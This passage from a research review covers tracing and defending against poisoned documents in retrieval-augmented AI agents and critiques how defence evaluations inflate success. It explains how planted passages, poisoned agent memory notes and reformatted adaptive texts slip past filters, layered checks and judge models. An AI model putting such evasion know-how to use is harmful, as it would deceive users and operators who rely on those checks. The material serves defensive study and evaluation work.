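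However, the second step tests whether a passage supports the reported answer, not whether the passage is false or malicious. If a customer reported the correct answer "No, only within 30 days" as an error, RAGForensics would probably remove the policy page, the FAQ entry and the terms of sale.

### Scoring each passage's responsibility

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, a later system from largely the same team. RAGOrigin first decides how much of the corpus to examine. It ranks all passages by their similarity to the question and divides them into groups of five. Starting with the most similar group, it asks the language model the question again with each group and checks whether the model gives the reported answer. It stops once half of the groups tested have failed to reproduce that answer. If only the first group reproduces it, RAGOrigin examines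 ten passages; if only the first two do, it examines 20.

It then gives each passage three scores:

- ES is the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question.
- SC measures how well a small language model can predict the question's words after reading the passage.
- GC measures how well that model can predict the wrong answer after reading the passage and the question.

The software puts the three scores on a common scale, as RevPRAG does with activations, and calculates

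responsibility = (ES + SC + GC) / 3

Finally, it uses K-means to split the passages into two groups and flags the group with the higher average, so nobody has to choose a threshold or know how many passages the attacker planted.

Two of the three scores measure relevance to the question, and an accurate policy page is also relevant. The invented scores below show how the scoring could fail when the false passage is an ordinary forum post.

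| Passage | ES | SC | GC | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False forum post | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.24 |
| Policy page | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.58 | 0.47 |
| Delivery page | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.86 |
| Repair guide | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.86 |

The forum post has the highest score, 1.24, but K-means groups the policy page with it because the page's score of 0.47 is closer to 1.24 than to −0.86. RAGOrigin would then flag both.

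Such mistakes were rare in the published tests, which covered 15 attacks and seven datasets. In the main experiments, with nine attacks and five datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean passages and missed at most 1% of planted ones. After the researchers removed the flagged passages, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time. But many of the planted texts were written or optimised to rank highly for the question, so they probably stood out more than an ordinary forum post would.

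RAGOrigin's largest advantage over RAGForensics was on attacks that make the system refuse to answer. On two datasets, RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the texts planted in those attacks, because the texts contained instructions that misled the model judging them. RAGOrigin avoids this problem by measuring probabilities instead of prompting a model to judge the texts. Tracing took about two seconds per wrong answer on a machine with eight graphics processors.

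More general tools can also find which parts of a long context led to an output. *TracLLM* (2025) lists investigations after an attack among its uses, and *AttnTrace* (2025) traces outputs through the model's attention weights. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, two other general tools, ContextCite and AttriBoT, missed 24% to 52% of the poisoned passages.

### When nobody knows the target answer

Both methods need a wrong answer to start from. TRACE, the token-influence method by Chen and colleagues, needs only the question and the retrieved passages, so it can run before the agent answers. It calculates how strongly each token pushes the model towards starting an answer:

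influence(xᵢ) = ‖ ∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ) ‖

Here x₁ to xₙ are the token embeddings, y is a fixed opening such as "Yes, the answer is:", and P is the probability that the model writes y. As in GMTP, ∇ is the gradient, now with respect to xᵢ, and the bars denote its length.

In the first phase, the software takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps those that appear in at least four passages. In the second phase, it replaces the fixed opening with each of these phrases in turn and repeats the calculation. If influential words recur in at least three passages, it raises an alarm.

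At the balanced setting, the recurring words included at least part of the answer the attacker wanted the model to give in about 81% of attacks. For the lamp question, TRACE might return "90" before any customer had received a wrong answer. An employee could compare that figure with the real policy, then use RAGForensics or RAGOrigin to find every passage that supports "90".

TRACE was also faster than RAGForensics, taking about 1.2 seconds per question with Llama 3.1 8B instead of nine, and it detected more of the attacks. That comparison used a more sensitive setting than the balanced one, which also produces more false alarms. TRACE needs access to the model's gradients, and Chen and colleagues recommend it only as a first check before a closer investigation. It doesn't cover attacks that use a single planted document, because nothing recurs.

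### Finding the false sentence

Suppose someone has changed one sentence in the shop's terms of sale. Deleting the whole chunk would also remove rules about damaged goods and delivery. Cui and Liu therefore built RAGCharacter to find the exact words responsible. It masks one passage at a time in the logged prompt and reruns the model to find the passage whose masking most weakens the wrong answer. It then does the same with sentences and phrases inside that passage, and repeatedly halves the phrase with the most effect to find the shortest piece that affects the answer.

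Masking a passage in the logged prompt is a cleaner test than deleting it from the index and searching again. After a deletion, another passage takes its place in the search results, so the answer might change because of the new passage rather than the missing one.

### Unreported errors and honest mistakes

Someone has to notice a wrong answer before anyone can trace it. A customer wrongly promised a refund has little reason to complain, so the shop would more likely discover the error in its accounts, perhaps months later. Neither RAGForensics nor RAGOrigin handles attacks that cause random errors instead of one answer chosen by the attacker. RAGOrigin also covers only single questions, not conversations in which the answer depends on earlier messages.

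To separate attacks from the model's own errors, Zhang and colleagues ask the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, they conclude that the documents did not cause it. This identified 97% of such errors in their tests. But the check can mistake an honest error in a document for poisoning. If an employee forgot to update an old FAQ entry, the model alone would be unlikely to give the entry's outdated refund period, so the check would suggest poisoning. The tracing would still find the right document to fix, but the shop would need the document's edit history to know whether anyone meant harm.

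An attacker can also misuse the tracing system by reporting correct answers as wrong to get legitimate documents removed. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person check the reports. At the shop, an employee could compare the reported answer with the signed refund policy before deleting any document.

Documents may also mislead an agent only in combination. One forum post might claim that lamps belong to an "extended returns scheme", and another that the scheme allows 90 days. Neither post alone supports the wrong answer, so RAGForensics could miss both. RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of planted texts in a test of this kind, but each text started with the target question, which made it easy to link to the error.

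The leave-one-out test would work well on these two posts, because removing either one breaks the argument. It misses posts that each make the full claim. RAGCharacter may catch those too, because it leaves its first mask in place and searches again for up to three rounds.

The same problems arise with an agent's stored notes. In an example from *DriftGuard* (2026), the note that looked suspicious was a decoy, and an ordinary-looking one had inserted a malicious payment destination. Only neutralising the second note changed what the agent did. Finding this out by leave-one-out testing requires rerunning the whole task once for each retrieved note. The reruns would have to be done in a test copy of the system, or the agent might pay the money again.

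*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines such reruns with a search for notes that contradict similar ones, then removes the most suspicious notes and repeats the tasks. With GPT-4o, this cut attack success on question answering from 70% to 0%, while deleting the same number of notes at random left it at 74%. The researchers used the same tasks to find the bad notes and to measure the improvement, so the result doesn't show whether other tasks were still affected. They acknowledge that reruns may work less well when several coordinated notes support the same harmful action.

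### What deletion leaves behind

Once the manager finds the false forum post, deleting it from the forum removes only the original. The table lists other places where its claim might remain.

| What can remain | Why | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks | The indexing software made its own copies, and neighbouring chunks overlap | Delete every chunk linked to the post |
| Cached answers | The software stores replies to common questions | Clear the replies that used the post |
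| Summaries and notes | The agent has repeated the claim in its own words | Delete notes that came from the post |
| Index entries | The database may hide an entry without erasing it | Rebuild the index |
| Backups | Someone made the copy before the clean-up | Make a new backup, and clean any old one before restoring it |

Notes are hard to find unless the system has recorded their sources, as Motwani's tests showed. A note may also be stored in several places. In one *MemoryDojo* (2026) test, a planted email instruction ended up in two parts of an agent's memory after the first session, and the system was still supplying it to the agent before session 20. In another test, the search didn't return the poisoned note, but a link from a harmless fact brought it into the context anyway, so a manager who checked only the search results would have missed it.

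Index entries can remain after deletion because many vector databases use a graph called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), in which each embedding has links to its close neighbours. A search follows these links to find embeddings close to the question. Erasing an embedding would break the links that pass through it, so databases often just mark it as deleted and leave it out of the results.

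In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used products by adding 5,000 Wikipedia articles and deleting 500. In ChromaDB, they recovered all 500 deleted embeddings from the index file, practically unchanged. The FAISS index they tested has no delete function. The researchers could not read Weaviate's files directly, but the database grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which suggests that the deleted embeddings were still there.

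The study is mainly about privacy, because software can reconstruct part of a text from its embedding. In a set of biographies, the researchers recovered about a quarter of the people's names from deleted entries. With a poisoned document, the risk is instead that the search still passes through the hidden entry, which the model can't read, and this may affect which other passages the search finds. Chakraborttii and colleagues report that 95% of result sets differed between an index with hidden entries and one without them. But they placed all their test queries very close to the deleted entries, so ordinary questions would probably be affected much less.

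They propose encrypting deleted embeddings and destroying the key. This protects privacy, but the encrypted entry can stay in the graph, so they recommend repairing the links as well. For a small corpus like the shop's, building a new index from the cleaned documents is simpler. Even after a rebuild, restoring an uncleaned backup would bring the false post back.

### Testing the answers again

After the rebuild, the shop should ask the agent the affected questions again, in the customers' words and in a few other wordings. Removing passages moves others into the top five, and some of those may also be planted. The clean-up may also have removed a legitimate passage that the agent needed, in which case the agent would no longer promise 90 days but might be unable to give the real refund period.

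If the same wrong answer comes back, Zhang and colleagues conclude that poisoning did not cause it. To correct the answer, they add a correct text written to rank highly for that question. In a live system, the wrong answer could also come from a cache or a stored note, so the shop should check those before ruling out poisoning.

The log can also show which other customers received answers based on the false post. Removing the post from the index doesn't correct what the agent has already told them, so the shop would have to contact them and decide whether to honour the refunds.

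## How far can the reported results of defences be trusted?

Researchers who publish a defence for RAG almost always report that it works. Of the 118 papers on protecting RAG systems that Liu and colleagues surveyed, 108 reported an improvement, nine had mixed results and one reported that its defence made things worse. Many of these papers concern privacy, copyright or access, but at least 94% of the 47 papers on integrity, which includes poisoning and prompt injection, also reported an improvement.

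Liu and colleagues also rated how each team had tested its defence, and they don't conclude that the problem is nearly solved. They had some concern about independence in 109 papers, because researchers nearly always test their own defences against attacks they set up themselves. They had serious concerns about 72 papers that gave single figures without a measure of uncertainty. Only 48 papers tested defences against adaptive attackers well enough to raise little concern. Researchers may also be less likely to write up a defence that failed, which would further raise the share of reported successes.

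These ratings don't show that any particular result is wrong. Several studies from late 2026 examined more closely how a defence can do well in a test and still give little protection.

### Test poison that gives itself away

Kumar and Sahaym compared ten filters, including one of their own, on general, medical, financial and legal documents. They also reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences. In many of these, the poisoned texts had a superficial feature unrelated to their falsehood.

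The attack most commonly used to test defences comes from PoisonedRAG. Its released code adds the same kind of wording, which clean documents rarely contain, to every planted passage. A filter can therefore score well by reacting to that wording. A simple check that looked for nothing else had an AUROC of 1.000 on the original attack's passages.

Eight of the 21 evaluations used poison with this wording, including those of TrustRAG, RAGDefender and the tracing system RAGOrigin. In five others, the poison stood out for its length or repetition. Two used poison with neither feature, and six papers gave too little detail to tell.

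Kumar and Sahaym tested how much the wording mattered by removing it from the original attack's passages and changing nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions. The table shows how four of the filters performed at their normal thresholds.

| Filter | Missed, with the wording | Missed, without it | Clean passages flagged, with | Clean passages flagged, without |
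|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, grouping only | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, so it became worse at ranking passages as well as at deciding which ones to remove.

TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost much less, because they look for results that resemble one another. But the attack plants five similar passages for every question, so the test still favoured them.

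The perplexity filter missed all of these passages, which a language model had written. It missed only 6% of the poisoned medical text, which Kumar and Sahaym had generated from fixed templates. Differences like this may partly explain why earlier studies reached such different conclusions about perplexity filters.

The feature that makes poisoned texts detectable also varies between collections. In the medical collection, the poisoned texts were much shorter than the clean ones. When Kumar and Sahaym evened out the lengths, their filter's miss rate rose by 98 percentage points, but removing the telltale wording raised it by only one. In the financial collection, evening out the lengths raised the miss rate by one point and removing the wording raised it by 42. A team that ran only one of these checks could easily conclude, wrongly, that its filter was responding to the content.

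### A good ranking can hide a bad threshold

Because AUROC depends only on the order in which a detector ranks passages, it can stay the same while a fixed threshold stops working.

In an earlier example, a detector gave four poisoned passages scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean ones 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. Suppose another attacker's texts look more ordinary and score 0.54, 0.53, 0.52 and 0.3, while the clean scores stay the same. Each poisoned passage still outranks the same clean ones.

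| Scores of the poisoned passages | AUROC | Miss rate at a threshold of 0.55 | Miss rate at a threshold of 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.90 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.54, 0.53, 0.52, 0.3 | 0.90 | 100% | 25% |

Neither threshold flags a clean passage. An operator who kept the threshold at 0.55 would catch nothing, and the AUROC would give no warning.

Something similar happened to Kumar and Sahaym's own filter on the medical documents. After they evened out the lengths with meaningless filler, its AUROC was 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poison at its intended threshold and 32.1% at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean passages.

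The filter had learned from its training data to treat short documents as suspicious. Once the poisoned documents were as long as the other documents, their scores fell below the threshold, although most still scored higher than clean documents. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained the filter without information about length, it missed only 2.6% of poisoned documents of this kind.

A new threshold can partly repair this kind of failure, but it causes more false alarms. It can't help if the filter's scores no longer separate poisoned documents from clean ones. When Kumar and Sahaym removed both the distinctive wording and the difference in length from the medical poison, their filter's AUROC was 0.503, about the same as guessing.

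An easy test set can also hide a badly chosen threshold. If the poison is obvious, a detector gives nearly every poisoned passage a score close to 1 and nearly every clean one a score close to 0, so almost any threshold in between gives the same result. In 12 of 26 combinations of collection and attack, three ways of setting the threshold led to identical decisions on every passage.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use. That rate matters because most alerts are false when poison is rare. It is also needed to interpret a low miss rate. On the financial documents, TrustRAG's grouping step missed less than 1% of the poison but removed 66.5% of the clean passages.

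Even a high detection rate with few false alarms may leave the agent with nothing to read. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five results for the original attack, it removed 99% of the poisoned passages. Nearly all of the results were poisoned, so it left no passages for 84 of 100 questions.

Kumar and Sahaym's study has limits. Each collection had only 21,000 to 34,000 documents, and the researchers tested the filters on 40 questions per collection with a single retriever. They wrote the poison for three of the four collections themselves, from published templates. They re-implemented seven published filters and ran the original code for only two of them, TrustRAG and RAGDefender. Re-implementation can introduce errors. In an earlier draft, a mistake in their version of one filter made it block most of the clean documents.

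Two simple measures have been proposed for judging a test set in advance: the share of poisoned passages with the tell-tale wording and the share whose length is normal for the collection. These measures indicated which collections would make filters look good, but gave the wrong indication for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and filter. The strongest evidence is the comparison that changed only one feature of the original attack's passages.

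### Prevented attacks and new errors

A defence can also change answers that were correct without it. *Prevented is Not Protected* measured this by asking each question under four conditions, with and without poison and with and without the defence. The model and the attacker's answer stayed the same throughout.

The table shows how many of Llama 3 8B's answers to 100 HotpotQA questions contained the attacker's answer. The defence was an adapted version of TrustRAG, and the attacker planted one passage per question.

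| Documents | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned | 60 | 60 |

The two 60s hide a lot of change. The defence removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others:

net reduction = prevented − introduced = 20 − 20 = 0

A paper that counted only prevented attacks could report that the defence had stopped a third of all attacks, even though the attacker's answer became more common on clean documents.

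These figures come from string matching, the usual method, in which software searches each response for the attacker's answer. It doesn't distinguish responses that endorse the answer from those that only mention it. If the help desk agent wrote "A forum post says 90 days, but our policy allows only 30", string matching would count the response as a successful attack.

When the researchers read the 40 changed responses, they confirmed 16 of the 20 prevented attacks but only six of the 20 new ones. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. By that measure, the defence reduced successful attacks from 35 to 11. The verdict was uncertain for nine responses without the defence and ten with it. Even if all of these had endorsed the attacker's answer,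 the defence would still have reduced successful attacks from 44 to 21.

Depending on the scoring method, the same responses can suggest that TrustRAG is useless or that it works quite well. The scoring method can also change which defence looks best. On Natural Questions, string matching found the attacker's answer in 46 responses with TrustRAG and 42 with RobustRAG's keyword method. The judge found that seven responses endorsed that answer with TrustRAG and 20 with the keyword method.

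Both methods showed that one defence, a prompt telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, did harm. It raised endorsed false answers on HotpotQA from 35 to 61.

A judge model can be wrong too. The researchers labelled 100 responses themselves without knowing which defence had produced them. When the judge gave a definite verdict on endorsement, it matched their label in 64 of 69 cases, but it gave no definite verdict on another 26. It was much less useful for measuring whether TrustRAG kept clean answers correct, because it gave no definite verdict on 147 of 200 HotpotQA responses. It therefore remains unclear how much the defence worsens answers for ordinary users.

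Small software errors can change the reported results as much as the scoring method does. An early version of the test program saved only the first line of each answer from the keyword method. That version found the attacker's answer in 23 of 100 responses, and the corrected version found it in 60.

The number of planted passages can also reverse a result. Two simple detectors in the study looked for unusual gaps or spread among the similarity scores of the retrieved passages. With one planted passage per question, each caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA while flagging about 1% of clean results. With five, neither caught any of the 96 successful attacks. A single planted passage scored much higher than the genuine ones, but when all five results were planted, their scores were similar. Filters that group similar passages are instead weaker against a single planted passage, so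 a test that fixes the number of planted passages will favour one type of detector.

The study used 100 questions from each of two datasets, and its versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG differ from the originals. Its counts are therefore more useful for deciding how to evaluate defences than for choosing one.

### Why layers can fail together

Using several defences seems an obvious way to make up for the weaknesses of each. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

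0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the same attacks fool all three, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing.

*TriShieldRAG* tested a system with three layers. The first screens individual documents for suspicious features. The second scores each retrieved document by its source, its relevance and how much vocabulary it shares with the other results. In the third layer, models from three companies answer from the remaining documents and vote. If they disagree, the system drops the least trusted third of the documents, searches again and holds a second vote.

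The researchers used the original PoisonedRAG texts, with five planted documents per question. They then tested an adaptive attacker who had no access to the retriever and who reformatted the documents but kept the false text. The table shows attack success, averaged over repeated runs of 100 questions.

| Dataset | Attacker | No defence | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Fixed | 79% | 1% |
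| Natural Questions | Adaptive | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Fixed | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adaptive | 86% | 85% |

In the original test on Natural Questions, the first layer blocked the planted documents for 99 of 100 questions, so the other two layers were hardly tested. Each planted document scored exactly 0.5, the lowest score that the layer would block, and the whole score came from a single feature. After the formatting changed, the first layer blocked none of the 500 documents.

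The next two layers made matters worse on Natural Questions. The planted documents shared more words with one another than the legitimate ones did, so the second layer tended to rate them as more trustworthy. When the three models gave different answers, the system dropped the lowest-rated documents, which were often legitimate. The models then voted again using a set with an even higher proportion of planted documents. Each layer worked as designed, but they all relied on the same documents.

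The second layer failed even though the researchers had labelled every planted document as coming from an untrusted source, which lowered the documents' trust scores. A real system would not have these labels.

Agreement between the models did not show that they were right. When all five documents were poisoned, average agreement was 0.96 and the attack succeeded on 99% of questions. The models came from different companies, but they were given the same false evidence. RobustRAG avoids this problem by having the model answer from each passage separately.

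The voting layer also led the system to throw out a clean document on 11 of 100 questions where there was no attack, after the models initially disagreed.

The harm on Natural Questions did not recur on HotpotQA, where the layers made almost no difference. The study used only one retriever and one set of three models, and part of the first layer was never switched on. A better first layer might have stopped this attacker. But the attacker did not optimise the text or probe the system, so the result underestimates what a determined attacker could do.

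*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis from November, seems to point the other way, because its three adaptive attackers did no better than an ordinary one. The system answered questions about British building rules, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. It used LightRAG, which searches both passages and a graph of facts that a language model has extracted from them. The defence combined a filter that checks each passage's source against a list of official documents, a check on figures in the graph, and a check that the cited evidence supports each sentence of the answer.

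Without the defence, the ordinary attack succeeded 15.7% of the time and the three adaptive attacks 12.0%, 8.8% and 0.5%. None succeeded against the full defence, but its source filter removed everything that was not on the official list, so no planted passage reached the model. Because the filter relied on the documents' source and the attackers had changed their content, the test provides little evidence of how the later layers would cope with an adaptive attacker.

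This fits with the TriShieldRAG result, where the first layer checked text that the attacker could rewrite. In the thesis, the attacker could not change the list. The experiment's list also included every legitimate document and no planted ones, which few companies could guarantee.

A second test in the thesis switched off everything except the check on answers. Again, none of the adaptive attackers had significantly more success than the ordinary one. But there were only 72 poisoned questions, and a statistical test on so few can detect only fairly large differences. If an adaptive attacker succeeded on four questions where the ordinary one failed, and never the reverse, the probability of this happening by chance would be

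0.5⁴ = 0.063

which is above the usual limit of 0.05. With five questions it would be 0.031. The attacker therefore had to gain at least five questions, or about 7 percentage points, to show a significant improvement. An advantage as large as the one in the TriShieldRAG experiment would have been obvious, but a gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

Even no successes on a random sample of 72 questions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

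The thesis also shows how a defence can get a low attack success rate by refusing to answer. The table gives results for the source filter and the answer check, alone and together, with refusals counted as wrong answers.

| Defence | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Clean questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
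| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

Combining the source filter with the answer check gives the lowest attack success rate, but the source filter alone is far more useful. Adding the answer check reduced the share of poisoned questions answered correctly from 85.7% to 19.4%. The check never found a contradiction in these runs. It withheld answers, many of them correct, because it could not confirm them.

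The source filter removed passages from unlisted documents, but the graph still contained descriptions extracted from those documents, and none of the layers checked where the descriptions came from. In two cases that He examined in detail, the false claim had reached the model through these descriptions.

### What a sound evaluation should report

Suppose the shop is considering a new filter whose seller reports that it cut attack success from 60% to 5%. The shop could ask for the full results under the four conditions. The invented figures below are for 100 refund questions.

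| Documents | Filter | Correct | Attacker's answer | Refused | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Off | 90 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Clean | On | 70 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Poisoned | Off | 35 | 60 | 2 | 3 |
| Poisoned | On | 30 | 5 | 60 | 5 |

The seller's claim is true, but the agent answers fewer questions correctly with the filter on, whether or not there is an attack. The shop might still want the filter if a false refund promise does it much more harm than a refusal, but it could not decide that from the attack success rate alone.

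The paper or seller should also explain how answers were judged correct or attacks successful. If this was done by string matching or a judge model, people should check a sample of the results, and the report should include the cases that the judge model left undecided.

For a detector, the following details are just as important:

- How the poisoned texts differ from clean ones in wording, length and repetition, and how the results change when the testers remove each difference separately.
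- The miss rate and the false-positive rate at the threshold in normal use, as well as the AUROC. Comparisons between detectors should use the same false-positive rate.
- Results with one planted passage, with several, and with more planted passages than honest ones.
- Results for each layer alone and for every combination of layers. In the thesis, the source filter raised correct answers to poisoned questions by 44 percentage points on its own but by only 15 when the answer check was also on.
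- Results against an adaptive attacker. The testers should confirm that the altered texts still reach the search results and still make the false claim, because a text that the retriever no longer returns has not beaten the filter.

Kumar and Sahaym recommend most of these checks. They also suggest publishing the results of checks that made no difference, since those results help show what a detector is responding to.

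Studies should report every rate with the number of questions tested and a range of uncertainty. An attack success rate of 5% on 100 questions is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 11%. Studies of systems that use a language model should also repeat the same test several times. In an early TriShieldRAG trial with ten questions, attack success on identical inputs varied between 40% and 70%. With 100 questions, the results differed by only a few percentage points between runs.

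Someone other than a defence's inventors should repeat the test, preferably with the original code and a different document collection. Only one of the 118 papers in Liu and colleagues' survey raised little concern about independence.
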